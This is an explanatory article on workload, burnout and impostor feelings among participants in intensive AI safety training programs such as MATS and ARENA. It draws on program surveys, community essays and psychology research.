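# Pacing, burnout and impostor feelings in intensive AI safety programs

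## What do intensive AI safety programs ask of participants, and how common is strain?

Intensive AI safety programs are selective courses and fellowships that train people to work on reducing the risks from advanced AI. They last from two weeks to about three months, mostly in person, and many cover housing and some meals so that participants can concentrate on the work. The two main formats are research fellowships, in which each participant carries out a project under a senior researcher, and bootcamps, in which everyone works through the same technical curriculum at the same pace. The best-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. Its bootcamp counterpart is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), in London. Some ARENA alumni have gone on to MATS, and MATS recommends ARENA to people who want to strengthen an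 application.

### The MATS fellowship

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the program that starts on 19 January 2027 runs for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. MATS may agree to 20 hours a week for an exceptionally strong candidate with other large responsibilities, but not for anyone who needs a J-1 exchange visa to attend in the United States. Fellows (called "scholars" in earlier cohorts) receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full program. MATS also pays for travel and housing, and provides an office and weekday lunch and dinner.

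MATS stipends and program lengths vary by cohort. The summer 2026 stipend was $15,000 for 12 weeks. The autumn 2026 program, the first since MATS moved to three fellowships a year, lasted 10 weeks and paid $5,000 a month. For summer 2027, MATS is again offering $19,200.

MATS expects fellows to spend 40 hours a week on research, which is an ordinary full-time week, and also to take part in core activities and most organized events. It does not say whether seminars and workshops count towards the 40 hours, so the total commitment may be larger. There is also little separation between work and the rest of the day. MATS (2026) told applicants that fellows share an office, meals and housing (each with a private room), and that there are social events every week, such as parties, film nights and hikes.

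Each fellow belongs to a stream, a group working under one mentor or mentoring team. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps when a project gets stuck. Midway through the program, fellows submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium.

After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, with a stipend, housing and computing paid for. Reviewers read those two milestones double-blind, and the mentor has to endorse the fellow. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and about 75% of all fellows continue. Still, the main program is also a trial period, and the mentor who helps a fellow each week also influences whether the fellow can stay.

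The work has no obvious end point. MATS tells applicants that fellows spend part of the early weeks working out what good progress looks like in open-ended research, and suggests that people who prefer a structured curriculum with clear assignments may want to reconsider applying.

### The ARENA bootcamp

ARENA's most recent round, ARENA 8.0, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for the field. According to ARENA's impact report, 27 people started and 26 finished. The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks, which all but two participants took. The next three weeks are taught and cover interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do). Participants spend the last week on a small project and career planning.

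A taught day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through programming exercises in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over Slack when they get stuck. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute feedback form, and an algorithm uses the answers to pair people who work well together. After the refresher, guest speakers come at least twice a week, sometimes in the evening.

The pressure at ARENA comes from the timetable, which moves on to new material whether or not a pair has finished the last set of exercises. Some participants reported getting through only about half of the planned material in the interpretability week. Few people take days off to catch up. ARENA recorded average daily attendance of 96% at ARENA 5.0, in spring 2025.

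In the summer of 2025, OAISI ran a shorter program, the *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (ARBOx), which fit a selection of ARENA's material and some replications of research papers into two weeks.

### Getting in

Both programs turn away most applicants, and the share they accept has fallen. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, put its acceptance rate at about 15% around the time of the 2023 cohorts, and said many of the people it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. MATS now gives a rate of 4–7%. Part of that range comes from how applicants are counted, since the rate is lower when it includes everyone who files a first application than when it includes only those who complete every stage. For summer 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, or a little over 5%.

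The rate fell even though the program grew. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes a cohort of 60 scholars with 15 mentors. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026 on its *Summer 2026* page.

ARENA also became more selective in little more than a year. It selected 33 people from about 350 applications for ARENA 5.0, roughly 9%. For ARENA 8.0, it received 571 applications and made either 30 or 35 offers, a rate of 5 or 6%. Its impact report gives both numbers, but 35 fits better because ARENA also says that eight of the people it selected could not come, and 27 started.

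### Burnout, exhaustion and impostor feelings

People use "burnout" loosely, so any figure for it depends on the definition used. The psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire most researchers use, describes three dimensions of burnout: exhaustion, cynicism or detachment towards the work, and a sense of being ineffective at it. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases uses nearly the same scheme and defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". It lists burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

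Exhaustion is therefore one part of burnout and can occur without the rest. A fellow who sleeps badly for a week before the symposium, takes a few days off and comes back wanting to continue was exhausted. Someone who returns from a holiday still drained, no longer cares about the project and doubts that they were ever any good at it is much closer to burnout. (Researchers still argue over how far burnout at that stage differs from depression, which is a practical reason to see a doctor and not only to rest.)

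Impostor feelings are a capable person's belief that they do not deserve their place and that others will find this out. They are not a medical diagnosis, and people can have them while doing good work.

### How common strain is in the field

The main figures come from a survey of people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes that the effective altruism community considers high-impact. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, led the team that ran the survey and discussed the results in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. In the interview, recorded in June 2026, host Luisa Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80 people. Greenberg gives a range of 60 to 110, depending on the question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Respondents were typically between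 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Greenberg's team showed respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor feelings (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Of the respondents, 52% said such challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg interprets the results to mean that most of these people find the work psychologically hard without being clinically ill.

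Those numbers are high, but there are several reasons not to apply them to MATS or ARENA. The respondents chose to take part, and people who struggle have more reason to finish a questionnaire about struggling, which would push the percentages up. People who had already burned out and left the field would be missing, which would push the percentages down. I don't know which effect is larger.

The sample is also small, at 80 answers. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either side of a figure like 60%, so the order of the items below the top one means little. The burnout figure counts people who said they had some experience of burnout, which Greenberg noted could mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. That definition is much looser than Maslach's three dimensions. The survey also covered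 working life in several fields and did not measure training programs, so its results combine people eight years into an animal welfare job with people who have just finished a bootcamp.

It is also unclear how much of the strain comes from working on catastrophes. Early-career academics report something similar. In *Nature*'s 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The questions differ, so the 51% and the 45% are only roughly comparable. But postdocs and MATS fellows share some conditions, such as short terms and repeated selection for the next position, that could cause a fair amount of strain whatever the research topic.

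### Why participants still rate the programs so highly

Participants in ARENA and MATS nonetheless gave the programs high ratings. ARENA reported average enjoyment of 8.9 out of 10 for its sixth round and 9.7 for its seventh, its highest so far. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars a slightly different question, how likely they were to recommend the program, and reported a score of 9.2.

| Program | Dates | Measure | Average out of 10 |
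|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | April–May 2025 | Enjoyment, 28 participants | 9.3 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | Enjoyment, 27 participants | 8.9 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | Enjoyment, 29 participants | 9.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | Enjoyment, 26 participants | 8.8 |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | Likelihood to recommend | 9.2 |
| MATS | Latest program as of January 2026 | Overall rating | 9.4 (median 10) |

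The programs collect these scores themselves, from people who may later want a reference or another place in a program. ARENA surveys participants on the last day, so its average excludes the person who left ARENA 8.0 partway through.

An average near nine can also include a few unhappy participants. At ARENA 6.0, 21 of the 27 participants gave a 9 or a 10, including eight 10s. The overall average was 8.9, so the other six must have averaged about 7. All six could have had mild reservations, or five could have been fairly content and one miserable.

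A person can enjoy a program and still find it a strain. ARENA 8.0 participants gave an average rating of 8.8, but about ten of them criticized the morning lectures, most often for their pace, and several slept badly because their rooms had no air conditioning in a heatwave. In Maslach's terms, a high rating is some evidence against cynicism but little evidence about exhaustion. Maslach and Michael Leiter call people who are exhausted but still engaged "overextended", and distinguish them from people with burnout. Five or 12 weeks may be too short for overextension to turn into burnout. Most MATS fellows go on to an extension at least twice as long as the main program, which would give chronic stress more time to build up.

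Enjoyment and strain may share a cause. Greenberg pointed out that believing one's work matters to the fate of the world can be motivating and can tie a person to a community that shares this belief. The belief can also make it hard to justify an evening off. One survey respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

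## How many hours are sustainable, and is overwork what burns people out?

The best figures on workload come from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Most of its 63 fellows lived and worked on one campus in Berkeley for ten weeks, and MATS worried that this would be bad for their work-life balance. It asked them about this at the end. Of the 56 who answered, 44 (79%) said the balance had felt appropriate, 8 (14%) said they had worked too much and 4 (7%) said they had not worked enough.

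About one in seven therefore felt overworked. Seven fellows did not answer, and if all seven had felt overworked, the share would rise to 24%. MATS ran the survey itself, on one cohort, after the program had ended. It asked about balance, not hours, so someone who worked 65 hours a week and liked it could give the same answer as someone who worked 40.

### What fellows say about their hours

One fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 estimated that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, sometimes 14, and another 2 to 8 hours over the weekend. By that estimate, a typical week was at least 52 hours and often more than 60, while MATS officially asks for 40. This fellow usually worked from about 9 in the morning until around midnight, with breaks, and found the pace "surprisingly sustainable".

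This is one person's guess about everybody else, and it may be skewed because someone in the office at midnight mostly sees the others who are there then. According to the account, such hours were possible because MATS took care of almost everything outside research, leaving fellows few chores or decisions. Someone who tries to keep the same hours in an ordinary job, and also has to shop and cook, has less time to recover.

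The same fellow described a "war mode" among the most committed people, especially some of the mentors. They worked extremely hard without caring much about money or promotion, and they lost interest in other things, such as browsing in a bookshop or seeing old friends. This differs from burnout in Maslach's sense because they detached from everything except work. But it left them with much less to fall back on if the work went badly.

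Selection adds to the pressure. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda runs a training phase before choosing the fellows for his MATS stream. In winter 2023–24, 30 candidates entered it and 10 continued. They had three weeks of remote teaching and exercises, then a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda based his decision mainly on the sprint. Jay Bailey, who took part a year earlier and did not get through, called the stream demanding and said Nanda expects it not to suit everyone and makes clear that there is "no shame in this". Bailey still found the training useful for deciding whether to stay in interpretability. MATS published this comment as a testimonial, and testimonials probably come mostly from people who were glad they took part.

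Other accounts are less positive about the pace. A participant in the second round of MATS, then called SERI MATS, went to late social events in the first three weeks and had team meetings at 10 in the morning. This person needed 10.5 to 12 hours of sleep, got less than that almost every day, and guessed that they lost more than 20% of the workshops' value to tiredness. They kept staying up late even on nights with no event. After a reader pointed out that needing so much sleep is unusual, doctors diagnosed sleep apnea and narcolepsy.

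A researcher on a three-month interpretability fellowship in Oxford worked on three projects at once, at first doing the fellowship project by day and the others by night, then giving each project its own days. Neither arrangement worked. After months of seven-day weeks, only one project, the resubmission of an existing paper, had reached a satisfying state. The researcher did not burn out, which surprised a friend, but the long hours produced little because so much of the time was spent switching between problems.

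### The case for 60-hour weeks

Some people think AI risk is an emergency that justifies working long hours and putting normal life on hold. Anna Salamon (2022), who had worked on AI safety for over a decade, questioned this in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* She wrote that it depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep can make sense if only the next five hours matter, but it makes little sense over a year. If nobody has a reliable plan, broadly useful things such as curiosity, health and friendships are likely to be worth more than extra hours on one particular task.

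Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied in the comments that a fairly high rate of burnout might be acceptable. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. Their best bet could be to try 60 and leave the field for good if they burn out. The argument is stronger if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for instance because many more people will soon join the field. Shlegeris said he was very unconfident about all this.

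Salamon conceded part of it. If AI safety came down to one engineering project, and each person mattered to it for only a year or two, people working 60 hours would probably produce more. She gave three reasons why the field is not like that:

- New people get better with practice. Someone who is still around and thinking clearly in two years may be worth more then than now, which offsets much of the advantage of working early.
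- A person who misses the hiring bar at one organization does not contribute nothing, because they can do something useful elsewhere. The organization also hires the next candidate, so all it loses is the difference between the two.
- Much of the work consists of noticing that a project no longer makes sense, and being willing to backtrack. In most cases Salamon expected more of this from people who average 35 hours than from people who average 60, leaving aside short sprints.

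Neither of them offered data on how research output changes with hours worked. Another commenter said that insight hardly depends on hours and cited the mathematician June Huh, but one exceptional mathematician is too little evidence to settle the question.

Suppose every hour is equally productive, an assumption that favors long hours. A person who works 60 hours a week for a year and then quits has worked 3,120 hours. A colleague working 35 hours a week passes that total after about 21 months. Shlegeris's bet succeeds only if the 35-hour colleague has no comparable job to do or the first year matters far more than the second.

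The trade is smaller for a 12-week fellowship. Working 60 hours a week instead of 40 adds 240 hours, or six ordinary weeks of work. A fellow who recovers after a week off still comes out ahead, at least in hours, but one who needs more than six weeks to recover loses more time than they gained.

Writing in 2022, Salamon did not expect transformative AI within two years. A reader who now expects only a year or two of useful human research has more reason to give weight to early work. That only partly supports working 60 hours a week, because Salamon's conclusion depended more on how poorly anyone understands what would make AI safe than on how much time is left.

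Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought that many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and wrongly assume that harder work will break them. Elias Schmied goes further than Salamon in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026). Schmied argues that work meant to reduce risk could increase it, so people need to keep checking whether their work helps. Schmied thinks that trying very hard makes them worse at this, because they have less time to reflect and more reason to believe that the effort was worthwhile. This argument would apply even to someone who never burns out. It is plausible for open-ended research, but weaker for a task whose value is already clear, such as finishing a paper that a mentor has approved.

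### Is it the hours, or something else?

People in the field blame burnout on at least four things: too much work, loss of hope, never getting away from work, and insecure careers. Each calls for a different remedy. Cutting hours should help if the cause is workload, but a month off will not make someone who has lost hope feel better. Someone who cannot get away from the subject needs time with other people more than time off, and someone worried about their next position mostly needs a contract.

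Working hours matter, but they do not seem to explain burnout on their own. One member of the effective altruism community who burned out badly wrote that some people can work 70-hour weeks for years because the work gives them enough in return, while others wear themselves out on 35. This person spent about two years in a job that was never quite good and never quite bad enough to leave, then one day at the office found it impossible to start working. The writer thinks that most people quit a job that makes them miserable, but that those who burn out feel unable to, often because the work has become their identity or they believe they are indispensable.

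If that is right, the fixed end of a 12-week program is a safeguard in itself, and one that a first job lacks.

#### Lack of hope

Another writer claims that burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork. People work on something they do not expect to succeed, and they believe they will die if it fails. The writer knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. The writer suggests checking whether the hopelessness extends to other plans, to tell whether it is the cause or a symptom. Someone who feels hopeless about everything is more likely to be depressed than to have reached a sober view of AI safety.

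This is probably true of some people, but "usually" looks too strong. In Greenberg's survey, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, about half the share who reported burnout. Even if all of them were also burned out, at least half of the burned-out respondents reported neither. Pessimism can also motivate people. The MATS fellow from early 2026 found it easy to work hard because things seemed likely to go badly by default.

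#### Work that never stops

The clearest account of work taking over the rest of life comes from a participant in the Generator Residency, a program that spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organizations. The participant saw a fair amount of burnout there and remembered one resident in particular, who arrived well connected and ready to change careers, burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional path. Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in Berkeley people talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties.

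Similarly, Salamon had written in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that a number of people told her AI safety or effective altruism had left them unable to have serious hobbies. She added in the comments that many did set days aside for leisure but could no longer enjoy them.

MATS's figures are some evidence against this explanation, since 79% of the fellows who answered were content with the balance after living and working among colleagues. But they had lived that way for only ten weeks, and many people stay in the same circles for years. The Generator participant also acknowledged that the place may have been unusually intense, and planned to interview people across the field about their relationships with family and old friends.

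#### Insecure careers

Zsolt Kelly Bene, who does not work in AI safety, compared the field with early-career academia and suspects that much of the strain comes from the short contracts and repeated selection common to both. Kelly Bene also suggests that people in AI safety may find it flattering to attribute their distress to the importance of their work.

Kelly Bene used GPT to find the academic figures, so they need checking, but the main ones hold up. *Nature* surveyed about 6,300 PhD students in 2019, and Inside Higher Ed likewise reported that 78% listed work-life balance among their top five worries. Slightly more (79%) listed job prospects, and just under half described a long-hours culture at their university. Greenberg's team asked about trouble switching off, which is different from listing work-life balance as a worry, so we can't tell from the two surveys which group has it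 worse.

Comparisons of mental illness are even less reliable. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, pooled earlier studies of PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* found that, of 1,265 students at one large university in Barcelona, 46.5% scored above its cut-off for depression and 40.6% above its cut-off for anxiety. Because the academic results differ so much, almost any figure from AI safety can look normal or alarming, depending on which study it is compared with.

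The causes academics name are more informative than the rates. According to *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, they include short contracts, job insecurity, strong competition, isolation and a lack of feedback. These researchers generally report high job satisfaction, which fits the high ratings fellows give their programs.

One reply to Kelly Bene was that AI safety is well funded and lacks academia's insecurity, so similar levels of distress would suggest that the work itself is especially burdensome. Bene answered that the money has not produced many secure jobs. By one estimate, which is probably an undercount, AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. People who run talent programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because the places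 are counted per year and many are short or part-time. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, about one in five had done more than one fellowship. Many fellowships last about three months, while postdocs tend to have funding for a year or more at a time.

Fellows' job prospects after the MATS extension can be uncertain. The extension from April to July 2024 had 36 fellows. Of the 18 who answered a MATS survey about five months later, three (17%) had no work, though that is too few people for a reliable rate. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had joined a leading AI company as planned, although most had hoped to. It blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of safety jobs and partly on how it had prepared fellows for leaving. MATS now pays for fellows to take part, whereas in 2024 they generally had to win outside funding. That should ease worry about the next few months, but fellows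 still have to find a job when the extension ends.

Insecurity has the most evidence of the four explanations, though nearly all of it comes from academia. It also helps explain the long hours. The MATS fellow from early 2026 advised people without a strong CV to work as hard as they could during the program, because a good reference from their mentor was worth more than anything else they could get from that time. For someone in that position, overwork is a reasonable response to the selection process. Advice to rest will not change much unless the person can follow it without losing a place.

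### Pacing a 12-week program

No one has measured a threshold of weekly hours above which research fellows burn out, so any limit is a judgment. MATS's official 40 hours is a sensible starting point, with longer weeks treated as sprints that have an end date. People with an illness or other duties may need a lower limit. A productivity coach writes in *You're enough* that she averages under 40 hours because of chronic health problems, and that what her clients think they should manage often has little to do with what they can do now.

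A limit on hours only works if the fellow knows how many hours they actually work. Someone who is at the office from 9 until midnight might be working 13 hours or 9, and can find out by keeping a simple log for two weeks. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort listed help with measuring working hours among the useful things MATS's Community Manager provided. The Oxford researcher switched to a paper planner with three blocks a day, partly because copying out an unfinished task by hand made overcommitment hard to ignore.

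Having only one main project also helps. Old papers and side projects should be finished or paused before the program starts. Job applications also count as a second project, and the MATS fellow from early 2026 recommended leaving them for the extension. That is good advice for most people, but riskier for anyone who doubts they will get an extension. The same limit applies to work done through AI coding assistants. This fellow tried running four serious experiments at once with Claude, found critical flaws in all four, and went back to two.

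Sleep should be the last thing fellows cut. They can skip late events on the night before an early meeting, particularly in the first weeks, when habits form. Where the program pays for computing, they can also run experiments on more processors at once instead of working through the evening. Thirty-two graphics processors do as much computation in half an hour as two do in eight hours, so a fellow can often have the results before dinner. Anyone who is still tired after sleeping much longer than other people should see a doctor.

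Time off does more good if some of it is spent on things outside the field. A regular commitment is easier to keep than a general intention to relax. Examples are a sports team, a weekly call with a friend who works on something else, and the Sunday afternoons that the Oxford researcher kept for a bookshop and a novel. It is better to set this up before the program starts, because a fellow in "war mode" may no longer feel like doing it.

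When a deadline is close and the work will not fit, it is best to reduce the scope of the project. A fellow can drop a secondary experiment, test one model instead of three, or present a clear negative result, and should agree this with the mentor a couple of weeks ahead. Few people finish a paper in the main program. Most fellows in the 2024 extension felt they had only just built up momentum after ten weeks, and about three quarters went on to publish their results in some form.

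## Why do capable participants feel like impostors, and what helps?

The idea of the impostor phenomenon comes from two psychologists who worked with more than 150 successful women over five years in therapy, discussion groups and college classes. *The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women* (Clance and Imes, 1978) describes women with doctorates and academic honors who were convinced that they were not intelligent and had fooled everyone who thought otherwise. One expected her doctoral examination to expose her and was shocked when the chairman called her paper one of the best he had ever seen.

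These were clinical observations of mostly white, middle- to upper-class women, about a third of them therapy clients, so they can't show how common the feeling is. They are still useful because they explain why success doesn't cure the feeling. Some women feared exposure, worked extremely hard and did well, then credited the hard work rather than their ability, so the fear returned with the next task. Others hid their real opinions and never learned whether they would hold up. Some set out to charm a mentor, then dismissed the mentor's praise because they thought they had won it by charm. Clance and Imes also thought some women held on to self-doubt because other people punished women for looking confident.

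They believed the feeling was rarer and weaker in men. Later research doesn't support much of a difference between men and women. In *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (2019), Bravata, Watts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and found the feeling common in both sexes, and from adolescence to late career.

### Measuring impostor feelings

Most researchers measure impostor feelings with a questionnaire that Clance published in 1985. It has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very true"), so totals run from 20 to 100. *Impostor phenomenon and ambiguity tolerance in practicing physical therapists* gives the usual bands: up to 40 means few impostor characteristics, 41 to 60 moderate, 61 to 80 frequent, and above 80 intense. Many researchers also use a cut-off of 62 to separate "impostors" from everyone else.

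The choice of cut-off can more than double the share of people counted as having impostor feelings. In *Prevalence of the imposter phenomenon among chiropractors in South Africa*, 66.6% of 159 chiropractors had at least moderate impostor feelings, but only 26.4% scored 62 or higher. Bravata and colleagues list a Korean sample in which 39% counted as impostors with a cut-off of 58 and 24% with a cut-off of 62. Prevalence ranged from 9% to 82% across the studies in their review, largely because researchers used different questionnaires and cut-offs.

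Brauer (2026) argues in *Why we should move beyond treating the Impostor Phenomenon as categorical construct* that researchers should stop using cut-off scores to report prevalence. Nobody has properly validated the cut-offs, and the average score across 137 samples was 59.3, so a cut-off near 60 will classify roughly half of almost any group as "impostors". Three recent meta-analyses of medical students and health workers reported prevalence of 49%, 54.3% and 64.5%, about what one would expect from splitting a bell curve near its middle.

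This also affects how to read the 60% in Greenberg's survey. His team did not use Clance's questionnaire, so the figure can't show that people in AI safety are more prone to the feeling than anyone else. Average scores on that questionnaire from a MATS or ARENA cohort would be more informative, but neither program appears to have published any.

### How a selective cohort can produce the feeling

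Selection changes who a fellow compares themselves with. For its winter 2023–24 program, MATS had some applicants take a general programming test. 15% of the applicants got a perfect score, compared with 40% of the fellows it accepted. Someone with a perfect score stood out among the applicants but was fairly ordinary in the cohort a few weeks later, even though their programming ability hadn't declined.

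Education researchers call the resulting drop in confidence the big-fish-little-pond effect. A student among stronger classmates tends to think less of their own ability than an equally able student among weaker ones. *The Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combined 33 studies with about 1.3 million students. When the average achievement of a class or school was one standard deviation higher, students' view of their own academic ability was 0.28 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for each student's ability. The effect is modest, and most of the evidence comes from schoolchildren. Only two of the 56 estimates concern college students. They average 0.23, and one seems to measure the lingering effect of the students' former high school.

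No one appears to have tested the effect in an AI safety program. The closest study is probably *Big Fish in a Big Pond* (Jackman, Wilson and colleagues, 2011), which surveyed first-year students at an Australian medical school before and after their first exam results. Confidence did not fall, but only 20 of 133 students took part. Jackman and colleagues suggest that pride in getting in may have offset the effect of comparing themselves with strong classmates. MATS fellows could well feel the same pride.

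It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from students actively comparing themselves with others. *The Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on the Four Facets of Academic Self-Concept* (Hoferichter, Lätsch and colleagues, 2018) notes the criticism that researchers have often assumed this without enough direct evidence. Medical residents interviewed for *I never should have been a doctor* did say that constant comparison made them feel more like frauds. But self-doubt may also lead people to compare themselves with others, since *Impostors Dare to Compare* (Fassl, Yanagida and Kollmayer, 2020) cites research showing that people who already doubt themselves do so more.

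A fellow can accept being average in a strong group without feeling like an impostor, as long as they still think they earned their place. Three other features of these programs make it easier to conclude that the selectors made a mistake.

Fellows see their peers' strengths more easily than their confusion. They hear a colleague explain a paper at lunch, but don't see how long the colleague spent stuck on it. When Clance and Imes brought several women together, each found it absurd that the others thought themselves stupid, but still believed that she was stupid herself.

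Participants also come from different fields, and each notices the skills they lack. In winter 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had or were working towards a PhD, while 41% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. A software engineer who attended the ARBOx bootcamp in Oxford had years of experience building apps but struggled to remember the basic syntax of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The engineer was often the weaker partner in pair programming, where some partners had postgraduate experience in deep learning. In such a group, participants can easily compare themselves with the best programmer, the best mathematician and the best writer at once, a combined standard that no one participant could meet.

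Finally, open-ended research gives little early proof of competence. The MATS fellow from early 2026 spent about five of the 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments before settling on a project, longer than most streams take. At weekly meetings, the fellow sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have worked. That is a normal part of research, but someone new to research can't easily tell it from failure. ARENA participants at least finish exercises every day, although working in pairs makes any difference in speed obvious.

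### Do fellows underrate themselves?

The most direct evidence from a program comes from the same winter 2023–24 cohort, in which MATS mentors tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves on both technical depth and breadth of knowledge about the field. Halfway through the program, mentors' ratings averaged 7.4 out of 10 for depth and 6.9 for breadth. Fellows rated themselves on the same scales at the start and end, and MATS averaged the two ratings to estimate their view at the midpoint.

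This fits the idea that fellows underestimate themselves, but there are other explanations. On the depth scale, 5 meant average for a researcher in the field, so a mean of 7.4 would put the typical trainee well above average. That is possible in such a selective program, but it suggests that mentors, who had chosen these fellows themselves, scored generously. Mentors may also have compared fellows with other newcomers, while fellows compared themselves with their mentors. MATS defined breadth as understanding the plans of major safety organizations, and a mentor who mostly discusses one project with a fellow has little evidence for judging that.

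The timing of the ratings could also account for a good part of the gap. Fellows' self-ratings rose by an average of 1.53 points for depth and 1.93 for breadth during the program. If most of that rise came in the first half, averaging the start and end scores would understate their midpoint self-ratings by up to 0.8 points for depth and 1 point for breadth.

Exam results are a better test because they don't depend on anyone's generosity. Bravata and colleagues describe a study of 137 college students in which those with higher impostor scores expected to do worse on a midterm and were more anxious about it. Their grades did not differ significantly from the other students'.

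### Strong peers are also a large part of the value

Fellows often learn the most from the people who make them feel inadequate. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Only 46% of alumni responded, and those who had found a place in the field were probably more likely to respond. One respondent said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether this was a useful realization.

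The ARBOx engineer found that being the slower partner had advantages. The stronger partners were patient, and the engineer estimated that having someone demonstrate an unfamiliar concept was twice as valuable as struggling with it alone. People who avoid good colleagues to protect their confidence miss out on this help.

### What helps

A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety illustrates the problem with a character called Ezra, who has just joined a fellowship at an AI governance organization. Most of his peers went to universities like Harvard or Cambridge. He has ideas in his first meeting but keeps quiet in case they sound naive. His project is on AI regulation in China, a topic that is new to him. He searches online for hours because he thinks asking his supervisor would reveal that he is underqualified. He works 80 hours a week and corrects his slides until the last moment.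 When the supervisor says "Good job", Ezra takes it as politeness.

This is close to the cycle that Clance and Imes described. The therapist mainly advises Ezra to pay less attention to what others think of him, which he can't control, and more to what he is learning. He could keep a journal and note, for example, that he has become better at spotting papers with weak statistics. The therapist also recommends meditation to help him concentrate on the task in front of him, and professional help if the self-doubt goes back to childhood.

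Clance and Imes gave their clients a similar exercise. Each woman wrote down the positive feedback she received and how she talked herself out of believing it, then practiced accepting it. They also recommended groups in which high achievers could hear each other admit to feeling like impostors. They told clients to cut back on compulsive work gradually, because stopping abruptly could cause acute anxiety. They reported that this approach worked but did not compare it with anything else.

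There is still little evidence on treatment. Bravata and colleagues found no published evaluation of any treatment up to May 2018. Some evaluations now exist, mostly of workshops. *Educational interventions for imposter phenomenon in healthcare* (Siddiqui, Church and colleagues, 2024) reviews those from medicine and related fields.

The most relevant evaluation, *Intervening on impostor phenomenon* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), followed 51 students in a full-time, ten-week summer research program at a cancer center in Texas, a setting much like MATS. During orientation, the students attended a 90-minute workshop where they discussed why feeling stupid is normal in research, listed situations that set off impostor feelings, and worked out responses to them. At the end of the summer, their impostor scores were about the same as before. On one question, about fear that others would discover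 how little they knew, men's scores fell and women's rose. Yet many students wrote that they were coping better and were relieved to learn how common the feeling was.

The study had no control group, the people who ran the program also taught the workshop, and the surveys were not anonymous, so students had reasons to be polite. Students also came to believe more strongly that success in science depends on effort, which Chang and colleagues counted as progress. That belief could backfire for someone like Ezra, who works 80 hours a week partly because he credits everything to effort. A short workshop is cheap and probably worth running in the first week, but programs shouldn't expect it to make impostor feelings go away.

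Support from other people may matter more. Banner, O'Brien and Turpen (2026), in *Building graduate programs that support mental well-being*, surveyed 255 physics and astronomy graduate students at seven American universities. Lonelier students had stronger impostor feelings. Students with supportive advisers had weaker ones, and being less lonely and having a greater sense of progress accounted for almost all of that difference. About 75% of the students contacted did not respond, and a one-time survey can't prove that loneliness causes impostor feelings, since people who feel like frauds may also withdraw. Still, the results suggest that Ezra's journal is useful for his sense of progress, and that it would work better alongside regular lunches with colleagues and a supervisor who tells him what progress looks like.

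### When the doubt is justified

The main objection to talking about impostor feelings is that the label can make a problem with the program look like a problem with the person. Some critics prefer the word "impostorization". Wikipedia's *Impostor syndrome* explains that this term places the source in institutions whose practices make people question their competence and whether they belong. Banner and colleagues found moderate to severe impostor feelings in 86.4% of women and 54.4% of men, and nothing they measured, including loneliness and adviser support, explained much of the difference. Chang and colleagues cite studies linking impostor feelings to sexism and harassment. Teaching women to challenge self-critical thoughts does not stop colleagues from repeatedly talking over them.

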